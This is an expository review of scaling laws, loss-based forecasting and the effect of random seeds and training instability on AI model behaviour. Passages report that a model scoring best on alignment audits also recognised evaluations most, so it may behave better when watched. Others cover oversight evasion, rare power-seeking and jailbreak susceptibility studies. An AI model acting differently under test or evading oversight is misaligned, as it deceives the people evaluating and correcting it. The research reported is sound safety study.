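The capabilities of frontier models have been difficult to predict even on multiple-choice tests, which seem to avoid the problem of long answers because the model only has to pick one option. Schaeffer and colleagues returned to these tests in a 2024 paper and attributed the difficulty to the incorrect answer options.

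Unlike the pretraining loss, a multiple-choice score depends on how much probability each wrong option gets. Here is an invented example with four options, of which A is correct:

| Model | A | B | C | D | Loss on A | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.30 | A, correct |
| Large | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.20 | B, wrong |

A larger model can give the correct answer to a multiple-choice question a much higher probability than a smaller model does and still get the question wrong, because the probability of a wrong answer has risen too. This could easily happen if the wrong answer is a common misconception, which a better model of human writing would also learn.

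Schaeffer and colleagues followed the calculation from the log-probability of the correct option to its probability, then to its share among the listed options, and finally to accuracy. The relationship with scale weakened over these steps. Forecasting accuracy well would therefore require forecasting how the probability of each wrong option changes as models grow.

### How many tasks follow a trend

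Some studies have nonetheless found neat relationships between loss and task scores. To see how common they are, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to results that Gadre and colleagues had published on 46 tasks. In the favourable cases, a task score y follows a curve of the form

y = a × exp(c × x) + b

where x is the loss on some validation text and a, b and c are constants. This becomes a straight line if one plots y against exp(c × x), so it is easy to extend to larger models.

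Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, behaved this way. On the other 28, performance got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, varied too much to show a clear curve, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden rise. Lourie and colleagues took the tasks from well-known benchmarks, so irregular results are not confined to obscure ones.

The choice of validation text could also change the conclusion. One comparison used models trained on either C4 or RedPajama, two collections of text. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing sensible endings to short descriptions, the two sets of models followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When loss was measured on computer code, the C4 models seemed much better at any given loss. A likely reason is that C4 is web text with little code, so a C4 model has to be stronger overall to match a RedPajama model's loss on code. On CoQA, which asks conversational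 questions about a passage, the RedPajama models seemed better when loss was measured on C4 and worse when it was measured on code.

Small differences in procedure also affected which trends appeared. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten tasks that appeared in both Gadre's experiments and another project, measuring loss on the same text. Performance on CommonsenseQA changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean trend in the other project's. The two projects had used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, followed a trend in Gadre's results but seemed to have none in the other project's, because that project's models covered too narrow a range of losses for a trend to show.

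The 39% figure comes from one set of fairly small models and one list of tasks, so it is not the chance that a forecast for a frontier model will succeed. Average performance across tasks is also easier to predict than performance on a single task, because irregularities in single tasks can partly cancel out. Gadre and colleagues had themselves used small runs to predict the average error of larger models across a group of tasks. Lourie and colleagues add that better methods may yet make task forecasts more reliable, much as training neural networks went from notoriously difficult to routine.

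The reviewed studies do agree that models with the same loss tend to do about equally well on tasks, even if they differ in size or in the number of training tokens. Loss is therefore a better basis for comparing models than size alone, as long as the models have similar training data and their loss is measured on the same validation text.

### OpenAI's loss series

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using the loss to track progress across the industry (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on the loss, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

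To support the proposal, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are nats per token, the geometric mean probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%, which looks like a modest change for models so far apart in ability.

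In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the series, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR also gives a range of about four to ten times, depending on the fitting method.

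The cause of the break is disputed. The LessWrong user gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw treats this fairly mundane explanation as the default that other hypotheses must improve on, and criticises METR for leaving it out. It fits the shape of the series. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, describes the series as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart.

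Part of the curve could also come from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that it used little held-out text. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that recent models train more heavily on code, which would make them look better than they are on a test made of code. Some evidence from other models goes against Ord's concern. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured models with downloadable weights on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, and found that their losses on the three correlated strongly.

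The break greatly changes the forecast dates. GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest released model in the series, has a loss of 0.761. OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about five months at the recent rate, but in almost three years at the earlier rate. A scaling law can hold through such a break, because a company moves along the same curve faster when it trains larger models on more text.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, without naming them. The decision theorist and AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody on Earth had "predicted which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis".

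That claim is hard to check for every person and every capability, and OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming score came fairly close to being an exception. But the forecast concerned problems that smaller models could already solve some of the time. No one in 2023 could have used the scaling law to infer from a loss of 0.76 that a model would produce new mathematics. People made that connection after they had seen what the model could do.

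### Equal loss, unequal capabilities

In December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which calls the loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, and publishes Anthropic's own series. But the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which also teaches models to solve problems and write code.

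Comparing models with nearly the same loss shows how large that omission is. The table uses Kaplan's figures as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article about his post. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
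| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss on different text, so their figures are not comparable. Within OpenAI's series, o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

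A smaller example comes from two of Anthropic's recent models. An internal model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and a capability score of 175.8, while Opus 5.5 had a higher loss, 0.243, but also a higher capability score, 177.4.

Loss is still a useful predictor of capability over a wider range of models. Ivanov used a linear formula to predict the capability scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models from the base model's loss and the finished model's release date. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and had 8 billion to a trillion parameters. The formula fitted well, with an R² of 0.90. At a fixed loss, the predicted score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

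If the most advanced closed models behaved the same way, a cap on the loss could at most halve the rate of progress. Ivanov is unsure they would, especially once a cap gave developers a strong reason to look for improvements elsewhere. The release date is also a proxy for everything that improved over those 18 months, so the result does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Progress in capabilities and progress in loss have sped up at different times. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning took off. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat then. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, METR found no matching change in the trend of either Epoch's index or its own.

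In a note that Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers suggested an explanation, which they offer only as a hypothesis. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance to reason at length before answering. Capability tests allow such reasoning, but the loss measures how well a model predicts a fixed text without it. A developer can therefore raise test scores by teaching a model to reason better, while its base loss barely changes. Conversely, a better base model may not score much higher if it uses extra tokens no better than before.

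Kaplan also objects that customers do not buy models for their loss, so a developer facing a limit on the loss could make it look worse at almost no cost. Changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or adding another training objective, might be enough. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to some correct tokens, but it could still be highly capable.

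The other objection is that a cap would push developers towards smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. He acknowledges that lowering the loss also carries a risk, because models can then do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves people less to monitor. He replies that the models used as monitors will also improve, and he would track capability scores and tests of evading oversight alongside the loss.

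### Trends in dispositions

Kaplan's view that stronger pretraining may be safer is partly a claim about dispositions, which are harder to forecast from loss than capabilities are. A test of skill has right answers, and better prediction generally helps a model find them. A disposition concerns what a model does when it could do several things. A story about an honest clerk may be as easy to predict as one about an embezzler, and a network must be able to continue both. The scaling law therefore gives no reason to expect the finished assistant to resemble either character more closely as the loss falls.

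Researchers can still look for trends, and the first ones they found were discouraging. In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. The larger models they tested were generally less truthful. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, was 17% less truthful than a related model with 125 million. A model that gets better at predicting human writing can also get better at predicting the mistakes in it. Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that larger models were also more likely to repeat a user's stated opinions back.

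Kaplan's figures point the other way. Anthropic ran automated alignment audits on four finished models from the same generation and gave each a score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The models run from the smallest and weakest base to the largest and strongest:

| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
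| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan's explanation is that stronger base models generalise better from alignment training. This is compatible with the older results, which concern different behaviours in much weaker models with different training. But a developer could not safely assume that even the direction of the earlier trends would hold in stronger models.

Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. It is harder to interpret because Fable 5.2, which had the best alignment score, also scored highest for awareness that it was being evaluated. Some of its good behaviour may be a response to the test, and if so, the score overstates how well it behaves elsewhere. Four models are also too few to separate the effect of a stronger base from other differences between them. The score drops unevenly, by 0.09 from Haiku to Sonnet and by 0.31 from Sonnet to Opus.

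These scores describe models that Anthropic had already trained. A developer could test whether the trend is useful for forecasting by fitting it to the smaller models and publishing an expected score for the largest one before training it. The audit and the post-training recipe would have to stay the same, since a change in either could move the score. The developer would also need a way to tell a real improvement from a growing ability to recognise tests.

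In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues at Anthropic instead forecast how often a finished model will misbehave once many more people use it. Tests are small compared with real use, so they can miss rare behaviours. If a model does something harmful in one conversation in a million, a test of 10,000 conversations will miss it 99% of the time, but a billion conversations will produce about 1,000 cases.

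"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" describes a method that estimates, for each query, the probability that the model responds with a given behaviour. The highest probabilities in a sample grow predictably with the size of the sample, so researchers can extrapolate to more queries than they tested. The forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as in the test, for behaviours that included power-seeking actions and help with dangerous chemistry. The method needs access to the finished model, so developers can use it to identify risks before release but not before training.

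## How random seeds and initial weights change the outcome

A scaling law gives one predicted loss for each combination of model size and amount of data. But developers who repeat a training run with a new random seed get a different network, which will have nearly the same loss as the old one but may behave differently.

### Underspecification

Suppose a learner has two training examples, in which the input 0 has the output 0 and the input 1 has the output 1. The rules y = x and y = x² both fit perfectly, and a test that uses only 0 and 1 as inputs could not distinguish them. At x = 3, however, y = x gives 3 and y = x² gives 9. More examples at 0 and 1 would not determine which rule the learner adopts. That depends on other factors, such as a built-in preference for straight lines or the point from which learning starts.

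*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. The paper distinguishes this from training data that reward the wrong rule. For example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training images, so a second network trained on them would probably rely on it too. With an underspecified procedure, the defects can differ from one run to the next.

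Researchers can detect underspecification by retraining with new seeds. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small output layer.

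On the standard test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentence pairs in which the subject and object were swapped. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The worst copies had apparently learned to assume that one sentence follows from another if it reuses the same words, a shortcut that barely lowers accuracy on the standard test.

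D'Amour and colleagues also varied the pretraining seed. They took five BERT models that differed only in this seed and fine-tuned each one 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The resulting models were all between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, but they differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about professions. The correlation between their gender associations and US employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar values. Accuracy was almost unrelated to this reliance on stereotypes (rank correlation 0.08), so it could not have been used to pick the least stereotyped model.

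### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Chance differences between seeds could also explain some of the sudden jumps in ability that researchers have called emergent. Studies of scale usually train one or a few models of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from 200 seeds at each size for an addition task and 250 for a counting task. The addition models trained on examples up to length 35 and were tested on length 40, while the counting models trained on lengths up to 30 and were tested at 60. Passing either test required a rule that works beyond the lengths seen in training.

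At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that handled the longer problems well and one that failed. On the counting task, the researchers also followed individual seed numbers across model sizes, as a study with one run per size would. The curve for seed 93 showed a sudden breakthrough, while the curve for seed 205 was nearly straight. The same seed number generates unrelated initial weights in networks of different sizes, so each point on these curves is in effect a new random draw from the two groups.

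A simplified calculation shows how gradual change can look sudden. Suppose successful runs score 0.90, failed runs score 0.05, and a share p of runs succeed. The mean score is

mean = p × 0.90 + (1 − p) × 0.05

| Share of runs that succeed | Mean score | Commonest score |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| 60% | 0.56 | 0.90 |

If a larger model raises the share of training runs that succeed from 40% to 60%, the mean score rises moderately, but the most common score jumps from 0.05 to 0.90. If a developer trains one model of each size in independent runs, there is a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) that the small model fails and the large one succeeds, which looks like a breakthrough. There is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that the small model succeeds and the large one fails, so the ability seems to disappear as the model grows. In the remaining 48% of cases, both succeed or both fail, and the developer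 sees no change.

The addition results were similar. As models grew, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually, while the most common score jumped. No model with fewer than three layers learned to handle the longer sums, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, but most runs succeeded only at a larger size. On the counting task, the average score across all runs even fell over some ranges of size because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful ones kept improving.

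Zhao and colleagues checked whether the two groups came from all-or-nothing scoring. They replaced exact-match accuracy with the highest loss on any single token of the answer, which changes continuously, and the two groups remained.

Another experiment tested which of two rules a model learns for turning statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" A model could move the main auxiliary verb, which is correct English, or whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules differ on a sentence like "The unicorn that can sing does move", where moving the first auxiliary gives "Can the unicorn that sing does move?" All the questions in the training data fitted both rules, though other sentences in it favoured one or the other.

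The researchers trained 80 seeds for each setting. When 90% of these other sentences favoured the correct rule, three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules, which means they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%, so the larger models were more consistent but did not all learn the same rule. Increasing this proportion made models more likely to learn the correct rule, but some seeds still learned the wrong one even at 100%.

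Repeating the full pretraining of a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead started from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then trained the whole network further on mixes of news and questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. They did this 80 times for each mix.

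| Model | Share of MMLU data | Accuracy on MMLU across 80 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | Nearly all close to 0% |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | One group close to 0%, another at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion | More than 20% | All around or above 25% |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | All around or above 25% |

Guessing gives 25%, so a score near zero means that a model did not answer in the multiple-choice format. The two groups differed mainly in whether they had relearned that format, and to a lesser degree in knowledge. They remained distinct when the researchers measured loss on the questions instead of accuracy. The distribution of ordinary training loss across the same kind of runs had a single smooth peak, so a developer watching only training loss would have seen no sign of two groups.

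These experiments do not show how much frontier models vary. The models trained from scratch were small and learned artificial tasks. The Qwen runs kept nearly all of their pretrained weights, so they show variation in relearning a skill, which may differ from variation between complete pretraining runs. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reliably relearned the format from a mix on which only some of the smaller model's runs did. Large models may therefore be consistent on easy skills and vary mainly on those near the limit of their ability.

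### Tiny changes and the straight-line test

A new seed changes every initial weight, but much smaller changes can also affect the outcome of training. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues made two copies of a network, altered one slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. They removed all other randomness, so any difference came from the alteration. For a small image classifier called ResNet-20, changing a single weight at the start led the copies to different solutions. The same alteration had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only very large alterations, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, had any effect.

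Two runs almost never end with identical weights, so researchers need another way to decide whether they found the same solution. One common test moves in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measures the loss along the way. At a point α of the way between networks A and B, every weight is a weighted average of the two. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss rises above what one would expect from the two ends:

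barrier = max_α [L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B)]

Here θ_A and θ_B are the two sets of weights, L is the loss, and α runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a network has a single weight w and the loss (w² − 1)². One run ends at w = 1 and another at w = −1, both with zero loss. Halfway between them, at w = 0, the loss is 1, so the barrier is 1. Two runs that both end very near w = 1 have almost no barrier between them. Networks with a barrier near zero are called linearly mode connected, which researchers take to mean that they lie in the same low-loss region.

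Two networks can behave identically and still have a high barrier between them. A network that computes y = a × b × x gives y = x when both weights are 1 and also when both are −1. Halfway between these settings, both weights are 0, so the network outputs 0 for every input. In larger networks, reordering a layer's neurons can have the same effect, since it moves the weights without changing the function. Kwok and colleagues therefore tried to match up the neurons of their diverging copies before measuring the barrier, but this did not lower the barrier. A better matching method might have, but the copies' internal activity also differed more when the barrier was higher, so they had probably learned different functions.

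Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, had earlier used the straight-line test to find when the order of the data stops mattering. They trained an image network for a while, made two copies, and finished training each on a different random order. When they made the copies at the start of training, networks partway along the line between the two trained copies did no better than random guessing, for all but the smallest network they tried. When they copied ResNet-20 after about 3% of training, both copies ended in the same region. The larger ResNet-50 had to be trained for about 20% of the run before its copies did so.

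There is evidence that such regions can correspond to different behaviour in language models. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of McCoy's 100 BERT copies. The copies that used sentence structure and those that used the word-overlap shortcut lay in separate regions, with a barrier between them.

Developers can reduce the sensitivity but have not eliminated it. Kwok and colleagues found that raising the learning rate more slowly at the start and making the network wider and shallower both helped, but some barrier remained even with both changes. Pretrained networks withstood changes orders of magnitude larger than randomly initialised networks did, but more pretraining did not always make them more stable. On two language tasks, the BERT checkpoint with the most pretraining had higher barriers after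 fine-tuning than much earlier checkpoints.

Traces of the initial weights can also persist through training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that a transformer prefers particular tokens before it sees any text. These preferences differ between seeds, and statistical tests could still match a trained model to its own initial weights, even when models with other seeds had seen the same data in the same order. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) could tell which model had generated a text even when the models' training differed only in the seed. A difference that a statistical test can detect may still be too small for users to notice.

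### What stays stable across seeds

Average performance varies much less across seeds than these results might suggest. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 pretraining runs to the Pythia family, for a total of ten seeds at each of five model sizes. The seeds changed the initial weights and how documents were combined into batches. Models of the same size had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tasks and went through the main phases of learning at similar times. Their internal representations of grammar and meaning also developed similarly. Only two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, had unusual final accuracy, and both had sudden spikes in their loss during training.

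Agreement on individual answers was lower. Van der Wal and colleagues measured it with Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between the models, measured by κ, ended at about 0.5. If two models each spread their answers evenly over four options, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means they give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Two models can therefore have the same accuracy while getting different questions right.

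Seeds do not simply become more alike as training goes on, either. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full set of probabilities that Pythia models gave to the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(token) × ln [p(token) / q(token)]

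Models with different seeds quickly became similar while they were learning how common each word is. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, as they began to use context, they grew apart again even though they were all getting better at prediction. After that, the larger models slowly converged, but the smallest ones ended training about as different from each other as they had started. The models agreed most when predicting common words and function words such as "the", and less when predicting rare words, nouns, verbs and adjectives.

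Average benchmark scores seem to vary less between seeds in larger models. In results from *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) for models trained on randomly selected text, the standard deviation of the average score over three seeds was 0.41 to 0.56 percentage points at 1.34 billion parameters and 0.03 to 0.09 points at 3.33 billion. However, three seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and an average can hide opposite changes in individual benchmark scores.

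Some of the apparent variation between training runs comes from which examples happen to be in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but only an estimated 0.21 points would remain on an unlimited test set. For the larger model, the standard deviation would fall only from 2.24 to an estimated 2.08 points. Researchers therefore need to check how much of a spread in scores is test noise before attributing it to differences between the models.

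### Safety behaviour and values across pretraining runs

Test noise is a particular problem for measures of social bias. Van der Wal and colleagues saw large differences in gender bias between Pythia seeds, but attributed these to small and unreliable tests. The evidence from BERT that seeds affect gender bias is stronger. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), researchers reproduced BERT's pretraining with different seeds and trained several pronoun-resolution models from each reproduction. The seeds' average gender-bias scores had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with the standard deviation of about 0.05 expected if the pretraining seed made no difference. Two of the seeds still differed clearly after the researchers trained 25 more pronoun models.

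Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied safety training directly in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They asked whether a second pretraining run would give a model with the same weaknesses. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a harmful request that it should refuse. The researchers took models with a billion parameters, pretrained on 25 corpora with three seeds each. They safety-trained each model in two separate runs, using the same data in a different order, which produced 150 finished models. They then recorded how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts and compared these patterns between models.

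| What two models share | Average correlation between their patterns |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same corpus, but different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither a corpus nor a pretraining run | 0.779 |

Most of the drop came from changing the pretraining run, and also changing the corpus added little. The safety training was the same throughout, but its weak points depended on the base model.

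The corpus accounted for about 49% of the variation between models in the average failure rate, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety-training data for 19%, though all three estimates are imprecise. When Chang and colleagues compared two corpora using one model from each, they ranked them wrongly 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per corpus. A developer who tests a new data filter on a single model could therefore easily credit the filter for an improvement that came from a lucky run.

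Reusing a seed made models only slightly more alike. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the original seed, so the initial weights and data order were the same. After safety training, models from these runs had an average correlation of 0.844, against 0.814 for models pretrained on that corpus with different seeds. The remaining differences came from hardware, software and tiny variations in how graphics processors carry out arithmetic. This fits the finding that changing one weight can change the outcome of a run. Models that shared only their initial weights or only their data order were not detectably more similar than models that shared neither. Developers who get a base model with good safety behaviour therefore need to keep its weights, because pretraining again with the same seed may not reproduce that behaviour.

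The automatic judge in this study often failed to recognise refusals, but the gap between pretraining runs also appeared when the researchers labelled responses from four models by hand. All the models came from one family and had at most a billion parameters. Larger replications take far more computing time. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), researchers pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models from different seeds to study variation in test scores, and Chang and colleagues estimated that each took about 15,000 hours on an A100 processor.

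Other safety studies have varied only the fine-tuning seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five fine-tuned versions of the same model sometimes differed substantially in harmfulness. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that cognitive biases varied moderately across three seeds, with some close to zero in one version and much higher in another.

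Refusing jailbreaks and avoiding stereotypes are only part of what people mean by a model's values, but there seems to be no comparable study of how honesty or power-seeking varies between complete pretraining runs. Without one, it is hard to interpret small differences between models, such as the gap in misalignment score between Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how much a second Haiku pretrained on the same data would have differed from the first.

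## Instability and sudden reversals within a training run

A model's behaviour can also change sharply within a single run. Sometimes the loss jumps, which developers notice at once. They can repair or prevent most of these jumps. In other cases, the loss keeps falling smoothly while the model switches from one way of answering a kind of question to another, and then back again. These switches are harder to detect, and their cause is still uncertain.

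### Why a training step can overshoot

If the loss curves steeply, its slope changes a lot over the length of one training step, and the step can land beyond the lowest point. The simplest case is a network with one weight w and a loss of ½λw², where λ is the curvature, or how fast the slope changes as w moves. The slope at w is λw, so a step with learning rate η gives

new w = w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

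The loss is lowest at w = 0, so w is also the error. It shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which for a positive λ means

λ < 2/η

With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200.

| Curvature λ | Error is multiplied each step by | Size of an error of 1 after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 190 | −0.9 | 0.005 |
| 200 | −1 | 1 |
| 210 | −1.1 | 117 |

The minus sign means the weight jumps across the minimum at every step. At a curvature of 190, each jump is 10% smaller than the last, and at 210, each is 10% larger.

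A real network has many weights, and its loss curves by different amounts in different directions. The most steeply curved direction becomes unstable first, and researchers call its curvature the sharpness. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tracked the sharpness while training networks on their whole training set at every step. It tended to keep rising as long as it was below 2/η. In an image classifier trained with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

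At a learning rate of 0.01, a small network's sharpness reached the limit of 200, and its weights began to swing in the sharpest direction. The swings grew until the loss spiked about 215 steps later. But the sharpness then stayed at or just above 200, and the loss kept falling over long stretches while going up and down from step to step. This regime is called the edge of stability. When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate in a similar run, raising the limit from 200 to 300, the sharpness started climbing again and stopped at the new limit.

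Networks hover at the edge because two processes oppose each other. Ordinary training pushes the sharpness up, for reasons that Cohen and colleagues could not explain. The swings push it back down. A loss with two weights, ½uv², shows how this can happen. The curvature in the direction of v is u, and one training step gives

new v = (1 − ηu)v

new u = u − ½ηv²

Suppose η is 0.01 and u starts at 210, so v grows by 10% a step. While v is around 1, u falls by only 0.005 a step. Once v reaches 20, u falls by 2 a step and soon drops below 200, and v begins to shrink. The growing swings have moved the weights to a flatter region. Nothing in this example pushes u up again, but in a real network the sharpness would start rising again. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves why training on a different simple function ends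 with a sharpness just below 2/η.

Developers could avoid the edge of stability by using a very low learning rate, but training would take much longer. In one of Cohen and colleagues' comparisons, it took 3,700 steps instead of 1,000.

Language models train on small random batches, usually with AdamW or a similar optimiser, so their sharpness does not settle neatly at 2/η. AdamW divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average s of its squared gradient g:

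s_t = β₂ × s_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) × g_t²

If a weight's gradients stay very small, s, the optimiser's running average of its squared gradients, decays, and the optimiser takes larger steps for a gradient of any given size. When large gradients return, s takes time to grow back, and until it does the steps can be too large. While gradients are near zero, s halves in about 690 steps with β₂ at 0.999 and in about 14 with β₂ at 0.95.

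*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reports this pattern in a transformer whose loss spiked seven times. Before each spike, s, the running average of squared gradients, decayed at almost exactly the rate set by β₂. The spikes came when the curvature along the gradient, adjusted for AdamW-style scaling, stayed above 2/η for a sustained period, where η is the learning rate. Lowering β₂ made spikes rarer, but the randomness of the batches still made it hard to predict exactly when a spike would occur.

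### Loss spikes and their repair

Google saw roughly 20 loss spikes while training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model it described in 2022. According to *COPUS* (2026), the team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batches that had triggered it. Meta's OPT team handled similar problems by lowering the learning rate before restarting.

Later evidence suggests that the spikes have a cause other than bad data, so skipping batches may not prevent them. An experiment in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the recent average and restored the optimiser's earlier state, but this only delayed the spikes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) likewise reports that rollbacks helped only temporarily with DeepSeek's largest models. If the weights and the optimiser's averages are already unstable,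 a later batch can set off a spike even after the batch that first triggered one is skipped.

Developers mostly ignore spikes that last a few steps. Wide spikes can do serious damage. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), which describes the training of a 300-billion-parameter model, mentions cases where benchmark results fell close to random guessing. The model's developers skipped the affected update, put the data back into later batches, and lowered the learning rate if the spike continued. During the training of *K2-V2* (2025), most spikes came in the first 40% of the run. The team trained through a narrow spike and returned to an earlier checkpoint after a cluster of wide ones.

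It is less clear how much lasting harm a spike does when the loss recovers quickly. In 2025 the Marin project published the loss curve of its 32-billion-parameter model, which showed spikes that were each followed by a quick recovery. Some people told the team that the spikes had already doomed the run, while others thought the model was probably fine. The team eventually fixed the problem by normalising the queries and keys in the attention heads.

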